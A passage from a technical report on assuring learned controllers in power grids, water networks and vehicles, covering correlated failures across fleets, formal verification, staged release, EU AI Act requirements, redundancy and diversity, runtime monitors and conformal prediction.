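| Lower demand than at the start | 26% | 19% | 22% |
| Disconnected lines | 56% | 12% | 12% |
| Much higher generation | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Higher flow on the lines | 7% | 7% | 7% |

All three agents had failures in all five clusters, but the two learned agents had nearly the same mix and the baseline had a very different one. Shared weaknesses could explain the similarity, since one learned agent is an extension of the other. However, the published figures don't show whether the two failed in the same scenarios. Two agents could have identical percentages and never fail together, so the table isn't enough to calculate an error correlation. The first cluster also doesn't prove that switching caused the failures, because agents that switch frequently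 will often have made many switches by the time the grid fails.

Some failures were due more to the test than to the agents. In 4,057 cases, about a tenth of the total, the adversary cut a line between two particular substations. The grid then collapsed within three five-minute steps, and no available action could save it. Counting these cases as agent errors would overstate how much the agents have in common.

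Lehna and colleagues also trained separate models to predict failures. The best one, built from decision trees, predicted whether the grid would survive or would fail in 5, 15 or 25 minutes. It was right 82% of the time, and 87% of the time on the simpler question of whether the grid would fail at all. It was least reliable when failure was 25 minutes away, predicting survival in 38% of those cases. Half the test examples came from grids that went on to fail. Failure is rare in a control room, so the model would give many more false alarms there for each correct warning.

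### Formal verification

Formal verification produces the guaranteed output limits mentioned earlier. Its simplest form passes a range of values through the network instead of a single number.

Suppose a small network sets the size of a battery's response to a frequency error x, measured in tenths of a hertz. It has two ReLU units, one equal to x when x is positive and the other equal to −x when x is negative. Otherwise each is zero. The output is:

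response in megawatts = 30 × (first unit) + 30 × (second unit)

If x ranges from −1 to 1, each unit ranges from 0 to 1, and adding the two units' maximum contributions gives an upper limit of 60 MW. This limit is valid but too high, because the two units are never on together. An exact method checks each pattern of on and off units and finds the true maximum of 30 MW. For a battery rated at 40 MW, only the exact method proves that the network's output stays within the rating. But the number of patterns can double with every extra unit, so practical tools start with limits that are quick to compute and split the problem only where these are too loose. The tools may find a proof or a counterexample, or run out of time.

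Andreas Venzke, Guannan Qu and colleagues applied exact verification to grids of up to 300 nodes in *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (2020). Optimal power flow is the problem of choosing generator outputs that meet demand at the lowest cost without overloading any line. A neural network can predict the answer much faster than an optimiser can calculate it, but its prediction may overload a line. Venzke and colleagues wrote the network and simplified grid equations as one optimisation problem, then searched for the pattern of demand that caused the worst violation.

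The proven worst case was up to ten times as bad as the worst case found by testing sample inputs. The worst errors occurred at the edges of the range of demand used in training, and training on a wider range than the network would face in use reduced them. Random tests of a network with dozens of inputs will almost never make most of them extreme at once, so the network could pass thousands of tests and still have a serious flaw under those conditions.

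Verification tools have since handled much larger networks. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for such tools, has included an image classifier with about 138 million weights, but the guarantees for that classifier cover only small changes to particular photographs. A controller needs a guarantee over its whole operating range, which can be harder to obtain even for a small network.

A proof about a policy holds for every exact copy, which makes it attractive for fleets, though an update that changes the weights requires a new proof. The proof doesn't cover inputs outside the chosen set, such as readings from a broken sensor or a grid with a different layout. Proving a limit on one action also doesn't establish what happens after a hundred, because each action changes the next reading. Littlewood and Strigini point out that proofs apply to a formal description of a system and its surroundings,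 and that the description can be wrong. Each of the price-following chargers discussed earlier could have been proved to respect its household's limits, and together they would still have overloaded the transformer.

### Many copies in one simulated network

A developer can look for such effects by running the whole fleet in one simulated network. Suppose a grid has a surplus of 100 MW. In each control cycle, every inverter measures the surplus and cuts its output by 0.2 kilowatts for each megawatt of it, or raises its output by the same amount if there is a shortage. All the inverters act on the same reading before any of them measures the result. With N inverters:

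next surplus = (1 − 0.0002 × N) × present surplus

| Inverters | After one cycle | After two cycles | After three cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80 MW | 64 MW | 51 MW |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8,000 | −60 MW | 36 MW | −22 MW |
| 12,000 | −140 MW | 196 MW | −274 MW |

With 12,000 inverters, each correction overshoots by more than the last, and the swings grow until the inverters run out of capacity or other equipment intervenes. This happens even though every unit measures correctly and acts in the right direction. The problem would not appear in a laboratory test of one inverter or a field trial of 1,000. In a real fleet, small differences in timing would reduce the swings, so a simulation in which all the inverters act at exactly the same moment may overstate them.

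In a useful many-copy test, the tester adds copies until something goes wrong, even beyond the number the developer expects to sell. The tester also gives all the copies the same wrong forecast, cuts off their shared server, or installs an update halfway through a storm. The tester should record which copies fail in the same run, because an average failure rate does not show how many fail together, and engineers need to know that to work out how much reserve to hold. Where the simulated devices may be unrealistic, engineers can connect a few real ones to the simulation, a method called hardware in the loop.

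### Staged release

Staged release limits how many units can fail while the developer gathers evidence. It can begin with shadow running, in which the new policy receives live data but doesn't control anything, as on Interstate 24. Shadow running adds no risk to the public, but it can't show how the network would respond to the policy's actions.

The next table compares two hypothetical flaws in the same fleet of 1,000 two-megawatt battery inverters, with each stage lasting two weeks. One flaw affects each unit separately, about once in 1,000 days. The other affects every updated unit during a regional event that happens once in five years.

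| Units with the new version | Most capacity lost at once | Chance that the stage misses the separate failures | Chance that the stage misses the regional event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 MW | 93% | 99% |
| 50 | 100 MW | 50% | 99% |
| 250 | 500 MW | 3% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 MW | Less than 0.1% | 99% |

An operator with 150 MW to spare could absorb a complete failure in either of the first two stages. If the flaw made the batteries charge at full power when they should be supplying it, the loss would be twice as large. The stages are good for catching the separate failures before the full release, but almost useless for catching the regional event, which would probably happen long after every unit had been updated. Even if each stage lasted three months, there would be a 95% chance of missing the event in any one stage.

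A small trial can easily miss a flaw like the school-bus fault in Waymo's software. The 3,067 recalled vehicles received only 12 citations in the eight weeks before the correction. If the citations were spread evenly over the fleet, an eight-week trial of 30 vehicles would have had about an 89% chance of receiving none. Tests aimed at school buses would have been a better way to find the fault.

A slow release also leaves the remaining units exposed for longer when the update repairs a known danger or a security hole. A developer can reasonably release a small repair faster than a new policy, provided that each unit can return to the old version quickly. The inverter update that restored unsafe settings showed that even a small change needs checking.

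### What official rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in road traffic management or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Cars come mainly under separate vehicle law. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main duties for these infrastructure systems to December 2, 2027. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

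The European Commission's *Article 9* requires developers to test a high-risk system before they sell it or put it into service, against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance. Article 15, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires them to declare the system's accuracy and make it as resilient as possible to errors, including those that arise from its interaction with other systems. That wording could cover fleets of identical controllers, but neither article explicitly requires developers to test many copies together or sets a maximum failure rate. A developer could therefore set and meet a threshold for a single unit without learning anything about the errors that copies share.

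Whether a controller is high-risk depends largely on whether it counts as a safety component. Under the new definition, a safety component is a part whose purpose is to prevent or reduce danger to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. Software used only for non-safety aspects of efficiency or performance doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A learned chlorine controller sold as a way to save chemicals would probably still be high-risk, because underdosed water can make people ill.

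Draft examples from the European Commission, written before the new definition, indicate which systems might count as safety components. They include AI that adjusts traffic lights or acts as a pressure sensor in a drinking-water network, but exclude tools that only analyse traffic flow. They also exclude forecasts of imbalances on the electricity grid. The Commission accepts that an error in such a forecast could mislead several companies and affect the grid's stability, but considers the link between the forecast and the harm indirect. This exclusion leaves a significant gap in addressing shared errors, because relying on the same forecast is one of the easiest ways for unrelated controllers to fail together.

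Systems in use before December 2027 are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly after that. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design does not change. A private utility that installs a learned controller in 2026 could therefore run it for years without meeting the Act's testing requirements. It is less clear whether retraining the controller would count as a significant design change.

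International standards on AI in safety equipment are still at an early stage. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. As a technical report, it offers guidance but sets no requirements. A more formal series, TS 22440, has the same scope, according to the British standards body BSI. ISO/IEC registered the part containing requirements as a project in May 2024, and the comment period for a draft of the part with examples closed in April 2026. For road vehicles, ISO (2024) has separately published ISO/PAS 8800.

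The older general standard for safety electronics, IEC 61508, does cover statistical evidence. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the standard recommends probabilistic testing, most strongly for the highest of its four safety levels, while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. The recommendation is therefore strongest at the level where the tests are least able to show that a system is reliable enough.

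The joint guidance that CISA and ASD's ACSC published with their partners in December 2025 is more practical, though voluntary. It advises operators to start on dedicated test equipment, where crude simulations allow quick changes, and then move to realistic systems with hardware in the loop. They should continue on the live system only after "sufficient testing", which the guidance doesn't define. It also notes that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing rather than industrial control. Finally, it advises operators to set thresholds in advance for returning to conventional control, such as a minimum level of performance or safety for the AI's outputs.

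## Redundancy and diversity

Some faults get through any amount of testing, so engineers also build systems that can keep working when one part fails. They install several channels, each a complete path from measurement to decision, and combine the results. This works well against broken hardware, but it protects against mistaken decisions only if the channels make different mistakes, which is difficult to arrange.

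### Duplicate channels and voting

In a protection system with two channels, each channel can act alone. For example, either of two float switches can stop a pump, so a tank overflows only if both fail. Engineers can instead design a system to compare the outputs of two channels and go to a safe state if they differ.

With three channels, a voter can follow the majority. If each channel fails independently with probability p, the majority is wrong when two or three fail:

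chance that the majority is wrong = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

If each of three sensors fails independently with a probability of 1%, the chance that at least two fail is about 0.03%. For a quantity such as water level, the voter usually takes the middle reading, so one sensor stuck at nine metres has no effect.

The three channels could also be three computers running the same pump policy. If a memory chip fails in one computer, the other two outvote it. But if the policy mishandles a frozen valve, all three output the same wrong speed, and the vote doesn't catch the error. Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, saw no point in testing a pair of identical image classifiers. Their network had given the same answer all 10,000 times they showed it one image, so they expected two copies to differ only through random hardware errors.

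Engineers commonly allow for shared failures with the beta-factor (β), the fraction of a unit's failures whose cause also disables its duplicate. For a pair of units:

chance that both fail ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

If p is 0.001 and β is 5%, both units fail about once in 20,000 cases, compared with once in a million if they were independent. For hardware, β is typically a few per cent. Two identical policies that receive the same readings make the same mistakes, so for those mistakes β is 100% and the second copy adds no protection. The beta-factor measures the proportion of failures that two channels share, but it doesn't explain why channels built separately would share any.

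### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

In N-version programming, separate teams write N programs to the same specification and a voter compares the outputs. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that such programs usually do not fail independently even if the teams do not communicate, contrary to what many engineers had assumed.

1. Each case has a difficulty θ, the fraction of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on it.
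2. If two teams work separately, their results on any one case are independent, so both programs fail on it with probability θ².
3. Averaged over all cases, one program fails with probability p = E[θ], and both fail with probability E[θ²].
4. The variance of θ is E[θ²] − (E[θ])², which gives:

chance that both fail = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

Suppose separately written programs fail with average probability p. If their failures were independent, two programs would both fail on the same case with probability p². In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the probability is p² plus the variance in difficulty across cases, where a case's difficulty is the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. A variance can't be negative, so on average the programs fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The two probabilities are equal only if every case is equally difficult,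 which Eckhardt and Lee consider unlikely in most applications.

Suppose that 1% of cases have a difficulty of 0.5 and the rest have a difficulty of 0.0001:

p = 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0051

chance that both fail = 0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.0001² ≈ 0.0025

If the failures were independent, both programs would fail together with probability 0.0051², or 0.000026. The joint failure rate is about 96 times that. Adding a second program that can act alone still roughly halves the failure rate, from one case in 196 to one in 400. A three-way vote hardly reduces it, because on the hard cases two or more of the three programs fail half the time, just as often as a single program does.

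Voting can even make failures more likely. If each hard case caused 60% of programs to fail, a three-way majority vote would be wrong on about 65% of those cases, and adding more programs would make this worse. When most programs get every case right, adding more helps, but slowly. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a single program fails on two in 10,000 cases, and no more than a tenth of programs fail on any one case. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 programs, compared with five if they failed independently.

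Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* describes the same effect in redundant systems generally, not only in software: whenever the chance of failure varies with operating conditions, the system is less reliable than it would be if its components failed independently.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions developed by different methods. A case can then have one difficulty for method A and another for method B:

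chance that both fail = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same cases are hard for both methods, but can be negative if different cases are hard for each. Suppose each method has its own 1% of hard cases, with no overlap, and the difficulties are the same as before. Both versions then fail together on about one case in a million, 26 times less often than if their failures were independent.

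Developers rarely know in advance which cases will be hard for a method, so they can't count on this result. But it is a reason to have developers deliberately design different algorithms, which *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (Baudry and Monperrus, 2014) calls enforced diversity, rather than only having separate teams work independently.

### Programs written by students and by AI agents

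*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decided from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it ran on a million random cases.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer when the arithmetic has limited precision.

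*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages were combined to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the initial tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The most common mistake was again geometric. Many programs used the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them. It appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems.

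Three-way voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, across all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. However, a single program with 10,469 failures contributes about 218 to the original average of 387, and the other two programs in a group can usually outvote it. Voting was much less effective against the common fault. Eighteen programs each failed between 100 and 1,000 times, most of them apparently on the same cases. If 18 of the 48 programs share a fault, 37.5% of single programs have it. In about 31% of groups of three, at least two programs have the fault and outvote any correct program, which is close to the 32% of groups that had any failures.

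Both experiments tested ordinary programs rather than trained policies, and both used the same problem. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compares how often a vote among programs is right with how often it would be right if the programs failed independently. A buyer could make a similar check on candidate products.

Voting cannot correct an error in a definition that every version uses. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a satellite catalogue whose publishers calculated each figure in two ways, using different programming languages and data structures. The two calculations agreed on seven published counts, but three were wrong, one by more than a factor of four, because both calculations relied on the same misreading of the source's status codes. The proposed remedy is to list every definition that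 the calculations share and check each against the original source. Even this can fail, since the first correction contained misreadings of two more codes. The inverter manufacturers made a similar mistake when they misread frequency limits before the Blue Cut fire.

### Experiments with redundant neural networks

In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021), Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic measured how much different kinds of diversity reduce the correlation between neural networks' errors. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters, varying the networks' design, training images and method of choosing starting weights. In a separate experiment, they trained five networks to recognise three-dimensional digits, with each network seeing the digits from a different angle.

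The last column of the table follows from the definition of correlation. If each network is wrong with probability p:

chance that both are wrong = ρp(1 − p) + p²

| What differed between the networks | Error correlation | Error rate of one network | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only chance in training | 0.71 | 8.8% | 6.5% |
| Method of choosing starting weights | 0.71 | 8.8% | 6.5% |
| Design (one extra layer) | 0.71 | 8.9% | 6.5% |
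| Training images | 0.58 | 10.4% | 6.5% |
| Viewing angle (three-dimensional digits) | 0.24 | 25% | 11% |

Changing the starting weights or adding a layer made no difference. Training the networks on separate images lowered the correlation but also made each network less accurate, so the chance that both were wrong stayed the same. Giving the networks different viewing angles helped most. A second network then repeated fewer than half of the first one's errors, compared with about three quarters in the first row. That result comes from a different and less accurate set of networks, so the comparison is rough.

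The correlation was highest when the networks were confident. Gottschalk and colleagues divided the letters into eight equal groups by the two networks' combined confidence. When both networks were trained on the same images, the correlation was at least 0.99 in the five most confident groups and 0.45 in the least confident. Training them on separate images lowered the correlation in the least confident group to 0.28, but it was still at least 0.98 in the four most confident groups. Errors in those groups are presumably rare, so these correlations may rest on few examples, but they suggest that a second network is least likely to catch an error when the first is confidently wrong.

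During training, the researchers also penalised pairs of networks for making the same errors. A moderate penalty reduced the correlation to about 0.5 and raised a pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point, from 93.5%. An extreme penalty reduced the correlation to below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy dropped from 91% to 72%.

In a driving-simulator experiment, by contrast, adding a second model helped more than adding a second camera. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, tested software that finds cars and other objects in camera images. One model with one camera was right on 81% of detections. With a second camera, at least one of the two results was right on 84% of detections. With a second model and only the original camera, at least one was right on 90%.

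The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because the size of each change matters. Gottschalk and colleagues added one layer to a small network, while Nagao and Machida combined models with very different designs. Their second camera was the same type as the first and only 30 centimetres away, and they scored it on objects visible from the first. Pairs drawn from three closely related YOLO models reached only 84–85%, while the best pair of dissimilar models reached 93%.

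Those percentages hold only if the system always picks the right answer when two models disagree. A real system needs a rule for choosing between them, and that rule can lose much of the benefit. On a standard accuracy score from 0 to 1, the best single model scored 0.588. A vote of four models, which kept any object that at least two found, scored 0.609. Adding a fifth model lowered the score to 0.559, and requiring all five to agree lowered it to 0.410.

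Doran and Reif found a similar drawback on handwritten digits. Two convolutional networks gave the same wrong answer on 0.21–0.25% of images. Pairing one with a simpler type of network hardly changed this rate (0.17–0.25%), but the mixed pair disagreed on about 1.5% of images, at least three times as often as the two convolutional networks did. A different provider or architecture is also only weak evidence that larger deployed models will fail independently, according to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026).

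### A second method of a different kind

None of these experiments paired a neural network with a physics-based method, such as equations for the flow in a pipe. The argument for doing so comes mainly from Littlewood and Miller's model. A network tends to be less accurate in conditions that were rare in its training data. The flow equations don't depend on how often a condition has occurred, but they give wrong results when an engineer has entered the wrong pipe diameter or left out a leak. The two methods should therefore tend to make errors in different cases. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) makes the related suggestion of combining neural networks with decision trees and rule-based systems.

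A second method won't help if it lacks the same information as the first. In the simulated New England grid, both the hand-written local controller and the learned policy that imitated the central one failed on fault F3 for this reason. A second method should therefore have its own sensor where possible. For example, a float switch can detect an overflow even if the pressure sensor and every program that uses it are wrong.

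The second method is often less accurate, which makes disagreements hard to resolve. Suppose a learned pump controller makes a bad decision in 0.5% of hours, a physics-based one does so in 2%, and their errors are independent. Exactly one of them is wrong in about 2.5% of hours, or about four times a week, and the learned controller is right in about 80% of those cases. Staff who always followed the physics-based controller would make four times as many bad decisions as they would with the learned controller alone. The physics-based controller would be useful only as an alarm if they always followed the learned one.

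Disagreement between two channels is easier to handle when one action is safe whichever channel is right. Knight and Leveson describe railway signals around Gothenburg, Sweden, that turned red when two separately written programs disagreed. A battery has no such safe action during a power shortage, because doing nothing also harms the grid. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) describes a self-driving golf cart that measured distance with a stereo camera and with lidar, which uses laser light. Two channels can't produce a majority, so the designers trusted the lidar more and used the camera to check it.

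Two controllers can also disagree when neither is wrong. One pump controller may plan to fill a tank in the afternoon and another to fill it overnight. Both plans work, but a voter that switches between them every hour might carry out neither. Averaging can be worse: if one driving policy steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the average steers the vehicle straight at it.

*Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016) notes that development and maintenance costs grow with the number of versions. When a utility replaces a main, for instance, engineers have to update the flow equations and may also have to retrain the neural network.

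Retraining can also undo the benefit of having two methods. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that detects attacks in computer traffic, and its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%. But of the 170,603 test cases, the retrained network got 784 wrong that it had previously got right. If the other channel already failed on some of those cases, both channels would now fail on them, even though the retrained one was more accurate on average. Engineers therefore need to test the two channels together again after updating either one.

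### Random delays across a fleet

Redundancy within one site doesn't stop thousands of sites from acting at the same moment. The cheapest remedy is often to give each unit a random delay. Britain's Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021 require new home and workplace chargers to wait a random time, by default up to ten minutes, before they start charging or change their rate in response to a signal. The maximum can be raised remotely to 30 minutes, and drivers can override the delay.

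Suppose 100,000 chargers of 7 kW each respond to the same low price at midnight. Without a delay, demand jumps by 700 MW at once. With random delays of up to ten minutes, it rises by about 70 MW a minute, which gives other equipment time to adjust. But by ten past midnight all the chargers are running, and demand is 700 MW higher in both cases.

A short delay therefore protects the grid's frequency but not a local transformer that can't supply all the cars at once. To lower the peak, the delays have to be long compared with the charging time. If each car charges for three hours and the starting times are spread evenly over six hours, only about half the cars charge at any one time. The random starting times in the simulated German village prevented overloads because they spread charging over much of the day, not over ten minutes.

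Random delays don't suit equipment that has to respond within seconds, such as a battery that supports the grid when frequency falls. The German refit instead spread out inverters' responses by giving them different frequency thresholds. Random delays also fail if every charger starts its random-number generator from the same value after a power cut, because all of them will then choose the same delay.

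### Several software versions in one fleet

An operator can also limit shared failures by running different software on different units. In the next table, the 1,000 two-megawatt battery inverters from earlier sections are split equally between software versions. Each version has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing in a given hour and disabling every unit that runs it, and the versions fail independently.

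| Versions | Capacity lost when one fails | Chance of any failure per hour | Chance of losing more than 400 MW | Chance of losing more than 600 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 MW | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 MW | 1 in 500 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 500 |
| 4 | 500 MW | 1 in 250 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 170,000 |
| 10 | 200 MW | 1 in 100 | 1 in 8 million | Negligible |

The average loss is 2 MW an hour in every row. An operator with 600 MW of reserve gains greatly from four versions, but would be worse off with two than with one, because the loss from either version alone could exceed the reserve. With 400 MW of reserve, even four versions are worse than one. Splitting a fleet therefore helps only if the reserve can cover the loss of any one version.

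The last column is also too optimistic for real products. If 10% of each version's failures come from a cause that disables all the versions, such as a forecast they share, the chance of losing all 2,000 MW is one in 10,000 however many versions the operator uses. Four versions then reduce the risk of a loss exceeding a 600 MW reserve by only about a factor of ten. This would still be worthwhile, but the operator could gain more by removing the common cause than by buying a fifth version.

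A serious objection to mixed fleets is that more versions mean more separate faults to find, and each version gets less testing from the same budget. By the 3/n rule, dividing 1,000 failure-free calls equally between four versions raises the upper limit on each one's failure rate from 0.3% to 1.2%. Engineers also have to repair four programs when they find a security hole. A rare problem is harder to recognise as a pattern when only a quarter of the fleet has it.

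This objection is strongest when the harm is proportional to the number of failures. The harm from a robotaxi crash depends little on how many other vehicles run the same software, and one version with four times the testing may well cause fewer crashes than four versions. The objection is weaker for a power grid, where losing 500 MW four separate times may cause no blackout but losing 2,000 MW once could. Simultaneous failures also matter to some extent for robotaxis, because hundreds of vehicles that stop together can block ambulances.

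An operator can get some diversity with little extra work by leaving part of a fleet on the previous version after an update. This limits the damage from a flaw introduced by the update, but not from flaws that both versions inherited.

Where each version runs also matters. Baudry and Monperrus describe studies that assign different routers or software to neighbouring points in a computer network. In one of these studies, a small amount of variety made the whole network more robust. A water utility could similarly alternate two forecasts between neighbouring zones, so that a zone with a bad forecast borders one that can send it water.

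## Monitoring for unfamiliar conditions and wrong outputs

Running different software in different places limits how many units share an error, but someone still has to notice it. A confidently wrong controller gives no warning, so engineers can add a runtime monitor, a separate program that checks the controller's inputs or outputs during operation. Some monitors look for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data. Others check whether the outputs make sense.

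### Four kinds of monitor

| Monitor | Input | Score | Threshold | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from training data | Sensor readings | How far they lie from normal readings | A level that few normal readings exceed | Familiar readings that now need a different action |
| Ensemble disagreement | Outputs of several models for the same readings | Spread of the outputs | A spread that is rare on held-back normal data | Errors that all the models share |
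| Prediction range | A forecast and the later outcome | Gap between them | The edge of the range | Misses that fall in the same hours |
| Physical check | Readings or a proposed action, plus equations | Size of the imbalance | The sensors' known measurement error | Harmful actions that obey the equations |

A common choice for the first kind is the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for sensors that normally rise and fall together. For two readings, z₁ and z₂ are the numbers of standard deviations from each sensor's average, and r is the correlation between the sensors:

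distance² = (z₁² − 2r × z₁ × z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

Suppose two pressure gauges on one water main have a correlation of 0.9. If both read two standard deviations above average, their squared Mahalanobis distance from the average is 4.2. If one reads two standard deviations above and the other two below, it is 80. When readings follow a joint normal distribution, only 1% of squared distances exceed 9.2, so a monitor with that threshold flags the second case but not the first. It would therefore miss a fault that raised both readings by two standard deviations, because that looks like a real rise in pressure. *A Multivariate Statistical Framework for Detection, Classification and Pre-localization of Anomalies* (2025) applies this distance to water networks and tries to tell leaks from sensor faults. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (Saxena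 and Scheinker, 2026) uses it in a particle accelerator to decide when to switch from a learned controller to a conventional one.

An operator could measure ensemble disagreement by giving five pump policies the same readings and comparing the speeds they choose. If they choose 68, 69, 70, 71 and 72%, the standard deviation is 1.4 points. If they choose 30, 55, 70, 85 and 100%, it is 24 points, which should trigger an alarm. The smaller spread shows only that the policies agree. The correct value can still lie outside the range of every model, as it did for many of the 2022 heat records.

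A physical check doesn't depend on what the models learned. In the six-zone example, each tank supplied 50 cubic metres an hour more than it received. If the level reading stayed steady, either a meter would be wrong or water would be entering unmeasured. The equivalent check on a grid measures the mismatch between power entering and leaving each connection point. *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow* (2026) scores a learned model by its average mismatch and also reports the largest mismatch, since an average can hide a serious violation at a few points.

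These balances can expose an impossible reading but not a bad plan. For example, a pump schedule that drains a tank still satisfies the mass balance. To catch it, the monitor has to simulate the proposed action and compare the result with a limit. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* does this one step ahead for each grid action. A one-step check can catch an immediate overload, but a schedule that lowers a tank by a few centimetres per step would pass many times before the water level came near its limit.

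### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a forecaster's past errors to build a range with guaranteed coverage. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, describe the standard "split" version, which could work like this for a town's daily peak demand:

1. An engineer fits a forecaster to old records, then tests it on 19 other days.
2. For each of the 19 days, the engineer notes the gap between the forecast and the actual peak. The three largest gaps are 10, 12 and 15 megawatts.
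3. For 90% coverage, the engineer takes the 18th smallest gap, which is 12 megawatts.
4. Tomorrow's forecast is 430 megawatts, so the range is 418 to 442.

The guarantee assumes that the 20 days are exchangeable, meaning that they could have come in any order with equal probability. Tomorrow's gap is then equally likely to hold any of the 20 places in the ranking, and it has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the 18 smallest. With n test days and a permitted miss rate of α, the general formula is:

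coverage = n(1 − α), rounded up, / (n + 1)

The 90% coverage holds even for a poor forecaster, whose range will be wider. But it is an average over all days. If one day in ten is hot, the range could cover 95% of mild days and 45% of hot ones. A heatwave or a new data centre can also break the exchangeability assumption by making the coming days unlike the test days.

Average coverage does not show whether a fleet's controllers all miss at once. A range with 95% coverage over a year misses in 438 of the 8,760 hours. Suppose 1,000 battery controllers each rely on such a range. If their misses are independent, about 50 controllers miss in a typical hour. If they all use the same forecast, all 1,000 miss in the same 438 hours. Every controller has 95% coverage in both cases. Those 438 hours could be about 18 consecutive days of extreme heat, when the grid has little reserve.

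Misses cluster in practice. In *Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting using Context-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2025), the coverage of standard methods was far from the 80% target in the early morning and evening. Giving more weight to past errors from similar conditions brought coverage close to the target at all hours. An engineer could also build a separate range for heatwaves, but a 95% range needs at least 19 past heatwave days, and a town may not have that many on record. Units that share a forecast can still miss together, even if its range is right 95% of the time in every kind of weather.

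### Ranges that adapt

Gibbs and Candès's adaptive method widens the range after a miss and narrows it slightly after a success. It does so by changing the permitted miss rate, α:

next α = present α + γ × (target miss rate − miss)

Here a miss counts as 1 and a success as 0, and γ sets how fast the method reacts. With a 5% target and γ at 0.005, the value used in Gibbs and Candès's experiments, a miss lowers α by 0.00475 and a success raises it by 0.00025. They proved that over T forecasts, whatever the data, the actual miss rate differs from the target by at most:

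(the larger of α₁ and 1 − α₁, plus γ) / (γ × T)

If the starting value α₁ is 5%, this is 191/T. For hourly forecasts over a year, the miss rate is within 2.2 percentage points of 5%. Over 30 days the limit is 27 percentage points, and over a week it exceeds 100, so it guarantees nothing. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this long-run average as a weaker guarantee than the standard one, though it holds under any shift.

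The method can also meet its guarantee with a range too wide to be useful. If a heatwave causes 11 misses in a row, α drops below zero and the range expands to include every possible value. The next forecast can't miss, but it gives a battery controller no information. By then, all the controllers in a fleet that shares the forecast would have been relying on wrong ranges for 11 hours.

Adaptation is still usually better than a fixed range. In the simulations of *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025), the standard method lost its coverage after an abrupt shift, while the adaptive one restored it. Detecting a shift is a poor substitute for adapting to it. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) followed eight supply-chain prediction tasks through the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage fell by less than 1% on some tasks and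 more than 70% on others. Standard measures detected a shift in all eight but were almost useless for predicting which would fail badly.

An adaptive threshold can't separate safe cases from dangerous ones when both have the same score. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) tests a faster way to check that a grid can withstand the loss of any single element. Simulating every possible loss in full is slow, so a quick approximation picks out those that seem safe to skip. Manoharan set the threshold for skipping on past data so that at most 15% of the skipped cases would overload a line. When the grid came under more stress, the share rose to 50–86% on two of three test grids. On the largest grid, an adaptive threshold couldn't get it below about 50%, because the approximation predicted no overload for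 97% of a group of line losses that all caused one.

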